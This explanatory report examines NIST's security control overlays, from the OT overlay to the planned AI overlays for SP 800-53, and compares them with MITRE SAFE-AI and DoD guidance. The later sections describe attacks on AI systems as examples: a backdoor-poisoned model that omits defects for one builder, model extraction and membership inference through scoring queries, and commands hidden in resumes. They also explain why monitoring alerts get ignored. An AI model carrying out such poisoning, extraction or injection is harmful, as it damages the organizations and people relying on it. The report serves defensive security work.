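The overlay has a small table for each control. NIST labels a control "Select" if it is already in the baseline, "Add" if the overlay adds it and "Remove" if the overlay removes it, whereas CNSS uses symbols. An "OT Discussion" follows the table, and readers are supposed to use it together with the discussion in the catalogue. Each addition or removal also has a rationale.

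#### RA-05: added discussion

RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, stays in all three baselines, and the overlay changes only its explanation. The organization chooses active scanning, passive monitoring or compensating controls based on the risk. If it scans actively, it should do so during planned outages and may need to take production offline first. It can also scan a replica of the system.

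The guide describes a method that needs no active scan. For example, staff at a water utility with 40 controllers in its pumping stations could visit each station, record every controller's model and software version, and compare the list with published security advisories. This would show which controllers have known flaws without sending them any messages, but it would miss unpublished flaws.

The catalogue still requires organizations to "monitor and scan". A strict assessor could object that the utility never scanned anything, so the utility should record its inspections as a compensating control.

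#### CA-08(01): a removal

CA-08 requires penetration testing, in which testers look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. NIST's high baseline includes CA-08 and the enhancement CA-08(01), which requires independent testers. The overlay keeps the tests but removes the requirement that testers be independent.

Stouffer and colleagues explain the removal by noting that testing OT takes special expertise, and that an organization may be unable to find independent people who have it. They still recommend independent testers where possible. The discussion of CA-08 deals separately with the danger of the tests, by suggesting a simulated system or a planned outage, so danger is not the reason for the removal. The case for the removal would therefore weaken if more qualified testers became available. For now, a high-impact plant can comply by using its own engineers,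 who may overlook mistakes in a system they built.

#### AC-11: a compensating control

The overlay keeps AC-11 in the moderate and high baselines. According to the OT discussion, the control assumes a staffed environment where people use displays, and organizations can tailor it where a system has no display, where it is in a locked enclosure or a room with controlled access, or where an operator must respond immediately in an emergency.

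As a compensating control, the overlay suggests placing the display in an area that only people with permission and a need to see the information can enter. Restricting entry to the room replaces locking the screen, so the operator can act at once and a stranger still cannot reach the controls. It does not stop a colleague who is allowed in the room from using a screen they should not use.

### Rules for compensating controls

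Stouffer and colleagues allow compensating controls when the equipment cannot support the original control, or when the organization decides that the control would harm performance, safety or reliability. The organization still has to achieve the original control's purpose, so the substitute does not count as a waiver or an exception.

The organization has to document three things in the security plan:

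- why it could not implement the baseline control;
- how the substitute provides equivalent security;
- its acceptance of any risk that remains.

A plant might write that locking the operator's screen could delay an emergency shutdown, that a badge reader restricts entry to the control room, and that the plant accepts the risk of misuse by someone on shift.

Many of the overlay's suggestions replace an electronic safeguard with a physical or manual one. Staff can post a printed notice if a device cannot display a warning at log-in. A remote technician can wait for a call from the site before connecting. Multi-factor authentication requires two or more kinds of proof of identity, and restricted physical access may count as one of them. This applies only if nobody can reach the system remotely, since physical barriers do not stop an attacker who connects over the internet.

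PE-06(04) requires organizations to monitor physical access to the system itself. NIST includes it only in its high baseline, but the overlay adds it to the moderate baseline, partly because physical controls so often compensate for missing electronic ones. The guide also notes that a locked room may be too coarse a control when the people inside need access to different functions.

An organization can also avoid an unsuitable control that contains a blank to fill in by tailoring it out, which NIST treats as equivalent to entering "none". The hypothetical bus companies removed AC-02(05), Inactivity Logout, from their baseline. The OT overlay keeps that enhancement in the moderate and high baselines but lets an organization record that no logout time applies. The effect on operators is the same, but each organization using the overlay has to consider whether inactivity logout suits its own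 system, a decision the bus companies made once for everyone.

### How many controls change

The overlay covers 19 control families. The totals below count the entries marked "Add" and "Remove" in the first 17, from access control (AC) to system and communications protection (SC), and leave out SI and SR. They count base controls and enhancements separately.

| Impact level | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
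| Low | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 17 | 1 |
| High | 17 | 2 |

Many additions apply at more than one level, so the table contains only 21 different controls and enhancements. Four of them were already in a NIST baseline for a higher impact level, and the overlay extends them to a lower one. The other 17 are not in any security baseline. They include AU-04(01), the transfer of audit records, which the overlay adds at every level because OT components may be unable to store large amounts of data.

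The overlay removes only two controls, CA-08(01) and SC-10, even though ordinary controls often cause trouble in a plant. It leaves most of the adjustment to discussion and compensating controls, so the list of requirements is longer but there is more freedom in how to meet them.

Several additions concern remote connections. At every level, AC-17(09) requires the ability to cut off remote access, and SC-07(28) restricts direct connections to public networks. At the moderate and high levels, AC-17(10) requires a way to authenticate remote commands, because a false command could injure someone or damage property.

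The overlay removes SC-10, Network Disconnect, from the moderate and high baselines on the grounds that AC-17(09) effectively covers its intent. SC-10 ends a connection when a session finishes or has been inactive for a set time. It applies to internal connections as well, while AC-17(09) concerns only remote access. Removing SC-10 is probably reasonable for devices that may have nothing to report for hours, but a forgotten session inside the plant's own network can then stay open.

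Other additions deal with failures. The overlay adds SC-24, Fail in Known State, to the moderate baseline, where previously only the high baseline included it. Shutting down is often the safest response to a fault in an office system, but in a plant, a valve that closes when its controller fails might cut off the cooling water. The organization therefore has to choose the right failure state for each process. For similar reasons, the overlay applies CP-12, Safe Mode, at all three levels.

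No entry in these 17 families sets a value for an organization-defined parameter, whereas entries in the Privacy Overlay do. One plant might review its system changes every month and another every year, and both could comply. Leaving these values open is hard to avoid in a document meant for every industry, from pipelines to lifts. In NIST's repository of overlays, Stouffer and colleagues call this overlay a "partial tailoring", and under the guide, sectors and individual companies are expected to add more specific ones.

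### NIST's repository and the evidence of use

The repository is a public website where organizations can voluntarily share overlays so that others do not have to repeat the work. NIST's *Control Overlay Repository* (2016) sorts them by origin into government submissions, public submissions (from companies, universities and non-profit organizations) and NIST's own overlays. NIST gives no warranty for any of them, and users have to judge whether an overlay suits their system.

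In April 2026, NIST's *Public Overlay Submissions* listed no overlays in the public category. Companies may still be writing overlays for their own use, since submission is voluntary and they have good reason not to publish details of their defences. NIST itself had produced only three overlays in almost a decade, according to *Navigating the NIST industrial control systems overlay* (2023), an article on the US government's Digital.gov site.

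Some evidence suggests that the Defense Department took the control systems overlay seriously. The department actively contributed to the 2015 edition, according to SERDP-ESTCP, its environmental research programmes. These programmes also produced *NIST SP 800-53 R4 and NIST SP 80-82 R2 Security Controls Merged*, which combines the 2015 overlay with the full text of the catalogue's controls. It explains that novices can find three or four separate documents confusing. The 2023 edition still requires readers to consult a separate document, because NIST left out the control text to keep the guide from becoming much longer. An engineer who looks up RA-05 in the overlay finds advice on how to scan, but has to open SP 800-53 to read the requirement.

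Neither the merged document nor the repository shows how many agencies apply the overlay, or whether plants that use it suffer fewer incidents.

Keeping an overlay current has also proved difficult. NIST requires contributors to its repository to update their overlays within a year of a new revision of SP 800-53, or it will remove or archive them. NIST's own OT overlay was late by that standard. Revision 5 came out in 2020, but the matching overlay didn't come out until September 2023. Until then, plants had an overlay written for the previous revision. AI overlays would face the same problem, and AI changes faster than industrial equipment.

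Stouffer and colleagues suggested that the OT overlay might serve as a model for others. They asked readers whether its level of abstraction was right and its examples sufficient and useful. Victoria Pillitteri, who presents the AI project, co-wrote the guide. The OT overlay covers its whole field, from factory robots to door locks, in one document, while NIST plans to divide AI into five use cases.

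## NIST's 2025 plan and its method

In April 2025 NIST held a workshop on its planned Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes results that a security programme should achieve, such as detecting attacks, and lets each organization decide how to achieve them. Participants found it useful but also wanted guidance on individual security controls, according to NIST's Katerina Megas, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk.

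On 17 June Martin Stanley, a NIST researcher, said the agency would release an overlay for SP 800-53 within six months to a year. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025) reports that he wanted the overlay to identify the risks unique to AI that cybersecurity can help with. He mentioned attackers who fool a model or steal the model or its training data.

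Stanley spoke of a single overlay. By 14 August, when NIST (2025) released its concept paper, the plan had grown into a series of overlays for five proposed use cases. NIST also opened a Slack channel where anyone could discuss the work with the project's leaders.

It is not quite clear whose idea the overlays were. NIST attributes the plan to feedback at the workshop in its bulletin *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. But GovCIO Media & Research reports that NIST held the workshop partly to discuss the overlay, so the agency may already have had one in mind.

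### The argument for overlays

In the concept paper, NIST calls modern AI systems "predominantly software" but says their security challenges and risks differ from those of traditional software, MeriTalk reports. A language model runs on servers with operating systems, user accounts and network connections. An attacker with an administrator's password can copy the model as easily as any other file. The existing controls on accounts, patches and logs therefore apply to AI systems too.

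NIST's case for overlays is largely practical. It notes that many organizations already use SP 800-53 and have staff and procedures for planning and assessing its controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev add that assessors can reuse the procedures in SP 800-53A. They say that existing AI security guidelines are often very high-level and that there is a need for guidelines organizations can assess consistently. A separate AI catalogue would need its own assessment procedures, and its users would have to work out which of its controls duplicated ones they already had.

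An overlay can also identify which controls in a long general catalogue matter most for AI. NIST (2026) asked reviewers of its outline for the predictive AI overlay to point out gaps, including any that require controls missing from SP 800-53.

The five use cases are:

- **Adapting and using generative AI:** an organization's staff use a system, such as a language model, that creates text, images or other content in response to prompts.
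- **Using and fine-tuning predictive AI:** an organization uses a model that learns from past data to forecast outcomes or sort cases, for example to screen job applications.
- **Using a single AI agent:** a system plans and carries out tasks with limited human supervision.
- **Using several AI agents:** two or more agents coordinate their actions to reach a goal.
- **Security controls for AI developers:** NIST maps SP 800-53 controls to its existing guidance for people who build models.

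Across these use cases, the overlays are meant to protect both the components of an AI system and the information in it. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), lists training and test data, model weights (the numerical values a model has learned) and configuration settings. NIST gave the project this name in October 2026.

### The four-step method

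At a public webinar in September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev proposed a method with four steps:

1. Identify the use case.
2. Assess the cybersecurity risks that AI brings to it.
3. Select and tailor controls to manage those risks.
4. Compare these controls with the ones the organization already has, and find the gaps.

The method assumes that the organization has a security programme with an explicit risk tolerance, controls in place, and a process for assessing and monitoring them. Without these, the organization would have nothing to compare in step 4.

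Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrate the method with a "notional" example of model poisoning. They list the relevant controls only by name, but the catalogue's text indicates how each could work against the attack. A hypothetical city planning office can show the steps.

#### Step 1: the use case

The planning office downloads a free language model and runs it on its own server to summarize building inspections. When someone asks a question, a program finds the relevant inspection reports and passes them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The office does not train the model. Its system fits NIST's generative AI use case, which includes models that an organization hosts on its own premises.

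#### Step 2: the risk

A risk assessment considers threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. Pillitteri and Vassilev also ask what is unique to the use case, and for generative AI they list 13 entries, including prompt injection, membership inference and leaks of information from users' interactions. Several entries overlap, for example data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning.

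The list also includes model poisoning, which can introduce biases as well as backdoors. In the planning office, a poisoned model might leave safety defects out of its summary whenever a report mentions a certain builder. Its other summaries would look normal, so staff might not notice for months. The impact could be severe if inspectors relied on the summaries.

An attacker could tamper with the model before the office downloads it, or break into the server and change it there. The office has to estimate how likely each is.

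#### Step 3: the controls

Pillitteri and Vassilev list ten controls and one enhancement, and leave the list open for more.

| Control or enhancement | Possible use against model poisoning |
|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | Only one administrator's account can replace the model. The program that answers questions can read the model file but not change it. |
| CM-02 Baseline Configuration | The office records the approved model, version and settings, so that staff can recognize a substitute. |
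| CM-03 Configuration Change Control | Someone reviews and approves each new model before staff install it, and keeps a record. |
| SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest | Encryption or write-once storage protects the model file on the disk. |
| SC-32 System Partitioning | The office separates the model from its public website, so an intruder on the website cannot easily reach the model. |
| SI-03 Malicious Code Protection | A scanner checks the download for harmful program code, which some model file formats can contain. |
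| SI-04 System Monitoring | Monitoring software raises an alert if an unfamiliar account opens the model's folder. |
| SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | A tool detects unauthorized changes to the model file, and staff respond to them. |
| SI-07(01) Integrity Checks | The tool runs its check at set times or events, such as when the server starts. |
| SI-10 Information Input Validation | Software rejects invalid data before a model can learn from it. |
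| SR-03 Supply Chain Controls and Processes | The office looks for weaknesses in how it obtains models and restricts staff to sources it has examined. |

Most of these controls work against an attacker on the office's own server but do little about a model that someone poisoned before the office downloaded it. For example, an integrity tool calculates a short code from the model file and compares it with the code on record. If the file was already corrupt when the office recorded the code, the two will still match. A malicious code scanner would also miss the corruption, because it is in the model's numerical values and not in program code. To catch a poisoned model, the office depends mainly on SR-03 and on testing the model's answers, though none of the eleven entries clearly requires such testing.

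The controls then need tailoring. The planning office could make four adjustments:

- It notes that SI-10 has little effect on this particular risk, because its model does not learn from what users type. It still needs the control to deal with other harmful inputs.
- It cannot divide its only server as SC-32 requires, so it moves the public website to a hosting company as a compensating control.
- It fills in the blank in SI-07(01) so that the tool checks the model each time the server loads it.
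- It adds a note to AC-06 naming the account that may replace the model.

#### Step 4: the gaps

In the last step, the organization compares the list with its existing controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev note that an organization may not apply every control to every component of a system. They advise identifying where existing controls do and do not address the AI-specific risks.

This advice matters because ten of their eleven entries are already in the moderate baseline of SP 800-53B, so a moderate-impact organization that only compared control numbers would find almost nothing missing. The exception is SC-32, which is in no security baseline.

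The planning office would find gaps in what its controls cover. Its integrity tool checks the operating system but not the model file. Staff follow the change procedure for software updates, but one of them swaps in new models without following it whenever a better one comes out. The program that answers questions runs under an account that can overwrite the model. The office already has SI-07, CM-03 and AC-06, so it has to extend them to the model.

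NIST could do the first three steps once for many organizations, as overlay authors normally do. The fourth step depends on what each organization has in place, so nobody can complete it in advance.

### From attack identifiers to controls

NIST revised the method in its annotated outline of January 2026. It now develops the overlays by

- mapping the attacks and mitigations in its taxonomy, AI 100-2e2025, to SP 800-53 controls;
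- identifying the controls that it assumes organizations have already implemented;
- tailoring the controls for the use case.

With the taxonomy, overlay authors start from a fixed list of attacks instead of the September method's open question about what is unique to a use case. Each control's entry in the outline ends with the identifiers of the relevant attacks. The entry also shows whether the control is in the moderate baseline, when in the AI system's life it applies, what NIST assumes about the organization, and how NIST has tailored the control.

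NIST has written eleven entries so far, all for predictive AI. Four of them (AC-06, CM-02, RA-05 and SI-03(08)) cite NISTAML.011 or NISTAML.026, the identifiers for model poisoning. The AC-06 entry applies least privilege to more than human users. NIST suggests that each training pipeline (the chain of programs that prepares data and trains a model) have its own identity, and that service accounts have access only to specific data sets, model files and computing resources. The CM-02 entry extends the recorded configuration to items such as machine learning libraries and the model's configuration files.

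The identifiers make it easier to search the overlay by attack, but the mapping is still rough. The entry for SI-04(02), which requires automated tools for real-time monitoring, mentions poisoning and evasion as attacks that such tools can identify, but its only identifier is NISTAML.031, for model extraction. A search by the identifier for model poisoning would miss this enhancement.

Nine of the eleven entries from the September example reappear in the outline, two in full and seven as candidates for inclusion. SI-07(01) and SR-03 are absent, although NIST proposes other enhancements and controls on integrity and suppliers, such as SR-04, Provenance. The omissions may not be significant, because the outline concerns a different use case and NIST describes its list as incomplete.

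### The moderate-baseline assumption

The outline assumes that an AI system is moderate-impact under FIPS 199 and that the organization has selected and implemented the moderate baseline. NIST therefore does not have to repeat ordinary requirements, such as those for passwords or backups, and includes a baseline control such as AC-06 only where it has something to add for AI.

Organizations can normally select a control enhancement only together with its base control. NIST allows an overlay to list an enhancement alone because it assumes that the underlying IT system already has the base control. For example, the outline lists SC-07(10), which concerns preventing attackers from taking data out of a system, without SC-07, Boundary Protection.

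An organization whose system does not match the overlay's assumed moderate baseline has to do more than follow the overlay. The baseline for a low-impact system does not include AC-06, least privilege, so the system may lack the control that the guidance on training pipelines extends. A private company that has never used SP 800-53 would first have to compare its own safeguards with the whole moderate baseline. A high-impact system starts with more controls than the overlay assumes, but its owner would have to decide whether guidance written for moderate systems is strict enough.

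Organizations that do have the moderate baseline face a less obvious problem, because their existing controls may not cover AI components. The planning office in the example had implemented SI-07, CM-03 and AC-06, but none of them covered its model. An overlay that treats a control as implemented can hide this kind of gap unless it tells the organization to extend the control to AI components. NIST does this for CM-02, and would have to do the same for any other control that organizations tend not to apply to models.

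NIST intends to revisit the assumption after feedback and has encouraged reviewers to suggest other ways of deciding which controls an organization can be expected to have.

### The planned reports

NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of Interagency Reports (IR), in this order:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| NIST IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| NIST IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
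| NIST IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NIST IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NIST IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems |

Four overlays cover the five use cases because the two agent use cases share a volume. Predictive AI comes first, although Pillitteri and Vassilev used generative AI as their example in September.

The first volume is to contain the background and assumptions common to all the overlays, so each of the others can cover only its own type of AI. An organization that uses several types can combine the overlays for them. NIST plans to revise earlier drafts as it learns from later ones and to complete the series in 2027 if it has the resources. It would then also release the overlays online as data that organizations could load into their own compliance software.

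The AI Risk Management Framework is NIST's voluntary guidance on making AI trustworthy in a broad sense, while the overlays deal only with cybersecurity. NIST lets organizations use as much or as little of the framework's playbook and the overlays as they like. The Cyber AI Profile covers securing an organization's AI, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The overlays provide controls for securing the organization's AI.

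### MITRE's SAFE-AI

In the month of NIST's workshop, MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, published *SAFE-AI*, its own attempt to connect SP 800-53 to attacks on AI. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) explain that NIST had not yet published guidance for securing AI systems. They worry that assessors used to ordinary IT will overlook threats specific to AI, because AI systems often behave unpredictably and models are "essentially opaque".

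Kressel and colleagues start from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of techniques for attacking AI, which draws on real attacks and demonstrations by researchers. They divide an AI system into four elements: the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software), the AI model and the AI data. For each threat, they list the controls that matter for each element. In all, they identify 100 controls that AI may affect.

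For data poisoning, for example, they assign SC-08, which protects information in transit, to the environment, the model and the data. They assign SI-10, Information Input Validation, only to the data. From these assignments, an engineer can see where in the system to apply each control, which NIST's September list does not show.

In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues list only one control for model poisoning, SR-03, although they also recommend controlling access, testing continually and recording how the model normally performs. NIST lists eleven entries, and the difference is partly due to how threats are classified. SAFE-AI's separate threat of "loss of models" includes malicious corruption, and the controls for that threat include AC-06 and CM-05, Access Restrictions for Change.

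SAFE-AI also describes the risk that remains after an organization has applied the controls. NIST's outline has no field for this risk. Kressel and colleagues warn that access controls do not eliminate insider threats, and that model poisoning may go undetected even with vigilant monitoring because there are so many ways to do it.

Kressel and colleagues wrote their report for assessors as well as engineers, and it includes questions to ask system owners about each AI-related control. It also covers AI services from outside companies. Provider and customer usually share responsibility for a control in these services, so the report advises the customer to establish exactly which parts it inherits and which it has to implement itself. NIST's moderate-baseline assumption leaves this division to the organization.

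### The Defense Department's tailoring guide

The US Department of Defense (DoD) issued the first version of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* in July 2024 and the second on 14 July 2025, a month before NIST's concept paper. DoD (2025) describes the contents as tailoring guidance and best practices, so DoD organizations can choose which of the suggested controls to apply, but they still have to assess and authorize every AI system.

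DoD takes its controls from CNSSI 1253, which its organizations must use even for systems that are not national security systems. The guide sorts the controls by phase: design and acquisition, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. In each phase, it marks whether a control concerns the AI model, the infrastructure layer that hosts it, or both. For example, during development it lists SI-07 for both, but SI-07(01) only for the model. In the second version, DoD added the controls for assessing models, which it considers the most significant change.

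The division affects how much work a team has to do. A model can inherit some protections from its infrastructure, such as a locked server room, and DoD wants developers to know which ones it inherits. NIST assumes more broadly that the moderate baseline is already in place around an AI system.

DoD's definition of model poisoning is wider than the one in NIST's taxonomy. It includes adding false records to the training data, changing existing records or their labels, and altering the learning process or the model itself. As general countermeasures, the guide recommends securing the training environment and monitoring training to ensure it uses the correct data.

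Ten of NIST's eleven entries for model poisoning appear in DoD's tables. The missing one is SC-32, although the guide elsewhere suggests separating the training environment from other networks. The tables list controls by phase rather than by threat, so they do not link these controls specifically to model poisoning.

The lists are also very long. For models in development, they include SA-08, on security engineering principles, and all 33 of its enhancements. DoD leaves the people responsible for each system to decide which controls are appropriate and feasible. A team worried about poisoning would have to work out which controls help against it. NIST's attack identifiers are meant to save teams that work.

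## The predictive AI overlay

NIST published its annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay on 8 January 2026 as a twelve-page discussion draft. It contains eleven worked controls and names 48 more that NIST might include.

NIST states that its list of controls "is not complete" and that the eleven entries only illustrate the level of detail it has in mind. The definitions and the instructions for use are still placeholders. NIST still described the overlay as in drafting in its May 2026 slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), so anything missing from the outline may be something it has not written yet.

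### Two scenarios and three stages

NIST builds the overlay around two business scenarios. In the predictive maintenance scenario, an organization uses a model to predict failures in its equipment from sensor readings. The system creates work orders for preventive maintenance, and the organization updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. The data are proprietary.

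In the recruitment scenario, a model scans job applicants' resumes, predicts how successful each candidate would be, and does the initial screening. The organization updates the model after successful or unsuccessful interviews and hires. NIST calls the input data public-facing because they come from outside the organization.

The concept paper of August 2025 had four scenarios, one for each combination of hosting and data. Abaya, in a recap for the IT company Pellera Technologies, describes them as follows:

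| | Proprietary data | Public-facing data |
|---|---|---|
| **Model at an outside company** | Automating a business process | Identifying possible malicious activity |
| **Model on the organization's premises** | Credit underwriting | Sorting resumes for hiring |

Each of the two new scenarios covers both kinds of hosting. The change shortens the overlay but drops the detection of malicious activity, where attackers always have a reason to fool the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy that supplies the overlay's attack identifiers, reports that researchers found the first poisoning attacks in this field, against software that recognized computer worms (2006) and spam (2008).

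The scenarios have had little influence on the control text so far. None of the eleven entries mentions sensors or job applicants, or gives separate advice for proprietary and public-facing data. Outside vendors appear only in the assumptions of three entries about acquiring and developing systems.

NIST also divides the life of an AI system into model training, deployment and maintenance, and labels a control "Continuous" if it applies throughout. Vassilev and colleagues use only two stages, placing poisoning attacks in training and evasion and privacy attacks in deployment. The maintenance stage is useful because both scenarios feed new data back into the model, which gives an attacker a chance to poison it long after launch.

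### The format of an entry

The entry for CM-04, Impact Analyses, shows the format. CM-04 requires an organization to analyse changes to a system for their effects on security and privacy before making them. The entry has these parts:

- **Identifier and name:** CM-04, Impact Analyses.
- **Moderate baseline:** yes.
- **Life-cycle stage:** continuous.
- **Assumptions:** the organization can build on the impact analyses it already does.
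- **Tailoring:** a new discussion warns that even a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. NIST extends the analysis to machine learning software and the data pipeline, among other things.
- **Attack identifier:** NISTAML.022, evasion.

The tailoring field can hold recommended parameter values, changes to the requirement or discussion, further related controls and references. The table gives the contents of all eleven entries, with the attack identifiers shortened to the part after "NISTAML".

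| Control or enhancement | Moderate baseline | Stage | What NIST tailors | Attack identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | yes | Continuous | Discussion | .011, .013 |
| CM-02 Baseline Configuration | yes | Training, maintenance | Discussion | .024, .026 |
| CM-04 Impact Analyses | yes | Continuous | Discussion | .022 |
| RA-05 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | yes | Continuous | Parameter, discussion | .024, .026 |
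| SA-11(02) Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | no | Training, deployment | Discussion | .013, .022, .05, .051 |
| SA-15(01) Quality Metrics | no | Training, deployment | Discussion | .022 |
| SA-15(08) Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | no | Training, deployment, maintenance | Discussion | .022 |
| SC-05(03) Detection and Monitoring (of denial of service) | no | Deployment, maintenance | Discussion | .031 |
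| SC-07(10) Prevent Exfiltration | no | Deployment, maintenance | Discussion | .03, .031, .032, .033, .034 |
| SI-03(08) Detect Unauthorized Commands | no | Continuous | Discussion | .026 |
| SI-04(02) Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | yes | Continuous | Discussion | .031 |

### What an assessor can check

NIST adds discussion to all eleven controls, sets a parameter value only for RA-05 and rewords no requirement. Assessors measure an organization against each requirement with its parameters filled in, so most of the new text is not binding. For example, the discussion of CM-02 advises organizations to include model files and data pipelines in the recorded configuration. An organization that leaves them out may still pass if the assessor applies only the general wording of CM-02.

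The six entries from outside the moderate baseline have more effect, because each adds a requirement for an organization that adopts the overlay. Under SA-15(08), for instance, developers must use threat and vulnerability analyses from similar systems, and an assessor can ask to see which ones they used.

These requirements come from a catalogue for general IT, however, and do not always match NIST's new discussion. SI-03(08) requires organizations to detect unauthorized commands to a computer's operating system. NIST's discussion in the outline extends this to unauthorized activity at every access point of a model and to commands hidden in incoming data. Suppose an applicant puts a database command in a resume. The discussion calls for software that detects the command on arrival, but an assessor who follows the requirement would test only what happens on the server's operating system. NIST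 would have to reword the requirement to close this gap, and the format of the entries allows it to.

SA-15(01) has a similar problem. According to its new discussion, organizations are not expected to deploy a model that misses their quality metrics. This is the firmest rule in the outline, but the requirement itself covers only defining the metrics and providing evidence of meeting them, not deployment.

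Still, the discussion can help an assessor decide where to look, because a general requirement often covers AI components that the assessor may not have considered.

### Four controls in detail

#### AC-06: least privilege for programs

AC-06 already limits the access of programs that act for people, and in the outline NIST applies it to services, models, pipelines and AI agents. NIST suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, for the service that produces predictions, and for the programs that monitor the model.

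In a hypothetical factory with a maintenance model, the training pipeline would read archived sensor readings and write new model files. The prediction service would read the approved model but could not change it. The monitoring program would read only predictions and logs. An intruder who took over the prediction service could produce false predictions for a while but could not replace the model. If someone did replace it, the logs would show which identity they used.

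NIST only asks organizations to "consider" separate identities, so an assessor could not fail the factory just for ignoring that advice. But a prediction service that can overwrite the model has access it does not need, which violates AC-06 itself. The added discussion of AC-06 makes this existing duty easier to recognize.

NIST also expects the necessary permissions to change during a model's life. A data scientist may need to edit training records while building the model but not a year later. NIST leaves AC-06(07), the enhancement that requires organizations to review old permissions, out of both the eleven entries and the 48 candidates. The factory would still have to carry out the reviews because AC-06(07) is in the moderate baseline, but it would have no advice on how often a changing model needs them.

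#### RA-05: when to scan

RA-05 leaves the frequency of vulnerability scans to the organization. NIST recommends scanning

- when the organization deploys the system;
- after significant changes to the model or pipeline;
- at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment".

The last item leaves another blank for the organization to fill in, so one company could scan every month and another every two years, and both would have followed the overlay. An assessor can test the other items. If the factory deployed its model on 1 March and replaced its machine learning library on 10 April, the assessor can ask for a scan from each occasion. The factory might reply that the new library was not a "significant change", which NIST does not define. It is also unclear whether routine retraining counts as one. If it does, a factory that retrains monthly must also scan monthly.

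In the discussion, NIST advises organizations to adapt their scanning tools to machine learning frameworks, specialized libraries that change frequently, model files and "dynamic compute resources". These resources can include servers that an organization rents for a few hours to train a model, which a weekly scan could miss.

A conventional scanner looks for known flaws in software. It may find that the factory's machine learning library is out of date, but it cannot detect whether a manipulated sensor reading causes the model to make a wrong prediction.

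#### SC-07(10): leaks through ordinary answers

SC-07(10) requires organizations to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information, and to test for it at a frequency they set. In an office network, an employee might exfiltrate customer files by sending them to a private account. Software at the edge of the network can recognize the files and block them.

A deployed model can also leak information through its normal outputs. Suppose a recruitment agency lets client companies submit resumes and see the model's scores. A client could submit 20,000 invented resumes and use the scores to train an imitation of the model, an attack called model extraction. The client could also submit a real person's resume and look for an unusually confident score, which may indicate that the resume was in the training data. Neither attack involves an unauthorized file transfer across the network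 boundary.

NIST recommends tests for "seeding", in which an attacker introduces data that make it easier to extract other information. It also says models need additional protections against privacy attacks, but does not name any in the entry. The agency could limit the number of queries per client or show a rank instead of an exact score. Either measure would slow the attacker but make the service less useful to honest clients.

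Vassilev and colleagues point out that a model may leak information about its training data even when cryptographic methods kept the data secret throughout training.

Two details of the entry need more work. NIST says in the discussion that the frequency of tests may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is, but it leaves the parameter itself empty. NIST also assumes that exfiltration may have less impact during training because ordinary IT methods may prevent it. Prevention makes a theft less likely, but it would not reduce the harm if a thief did copy the agency's training data and obtain every resume in it.

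#### SI-04(02): recognizing abnormal behaviour

NIST applies the automated monitoring in SI-04(02) to all interactions with the training data and algorithms, and to all activity of the deployed model. The tools should detect poisoning, evasion, and responses outside the model's established parameters. They then alert the appropriate staff according to the severity of the event.

An organization can use such tools only if it knows what is normal for its model. If the agency's model usually passes 15% of applicants but passes 60% one afternoon, something may be wrong. A client who submits thousands of nearly identical resumes is also easy to notice.

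A single evasion attempt is much harder to find, because the attacker designs the input to look ordinary. Suppose 10,000 resumes arrive in a month and ten contain a manipulation. A detector recognizes 90% of manipulated resumes and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The agency receives 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about one alert in 23 is real:

9 ÷ (9 + 0.02 × 9,990) ≈ 0.043

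Staff who investigate 200 innocent applicants every month may soon stop reading the alerts closely. NIST lets each organization define its own alert thresholds, so an assessor can confirm that the agency has a tool and a threshold, but the assessor has no common standard for how well the tool must work.

### Do the attack identifiers fit?

Every identifier in the eleven entries exists in the predictive AI part of the taxonomy. The outline also uses several that the earlier examples of attacks did not need:

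- NISTAML.024 is targeted poisoning, which makes a model misjudge a few particular cases.
- NISTAML.032 is reconstruction, in which an attacker infers the content of training data.
- NISTAML.034 is property inference, in which an attacker learns general facts about the training data, such as the share of applicants from one city.
- NISTAML.051 is model poisoning through the supply chain. It is a third identifier for model poisoning, besides NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.026.
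- NISTAML.03 and NISTAML.05 are headings for privacy attacks and supply chain attacks as a whole.

The clearest mismatch is in SC-05(03), on detecting denial-of-service attacks, where the only identifier is NISTAML.031, model extraction. The two are somewhat related, since extraction can take many queries and NIST's discussion mentions "uncontrolled queries". But extraction compromises privacy rather than making a system unavailable, as denial of service does. NISTAML.014, energy-latency attacks, would fit better, because in these attacks someone with ordinary access sends queries that make the model use unusual amounts of time or energy. The discussion also mentions corrupted data and manipulated test samples, which correspond to data poisoning and evasion.

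In June 2025, NIST reported that the taxonomy page with the predictive AI index contained an error, according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues. The error is unlikely to explain the misfit, because the entry for SC-07(10) correctly groups NISTAML.031 with other privacy attacks.

Several other mappings are weak or incomplete:

- **CM-04** cites only evasion. An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model, whereas CM-04 deals with changes to the system itself. An impact analysis might reveal that a change has made the model easier to fool, but poisoning or tampering would be a closer match.
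- **RA-05** cites targeted poisoning and model poisoning. A vulnerability scan cannot recognize false training records. The discussion is largely about software libraries, so the supply chain identifiers would suit it better.
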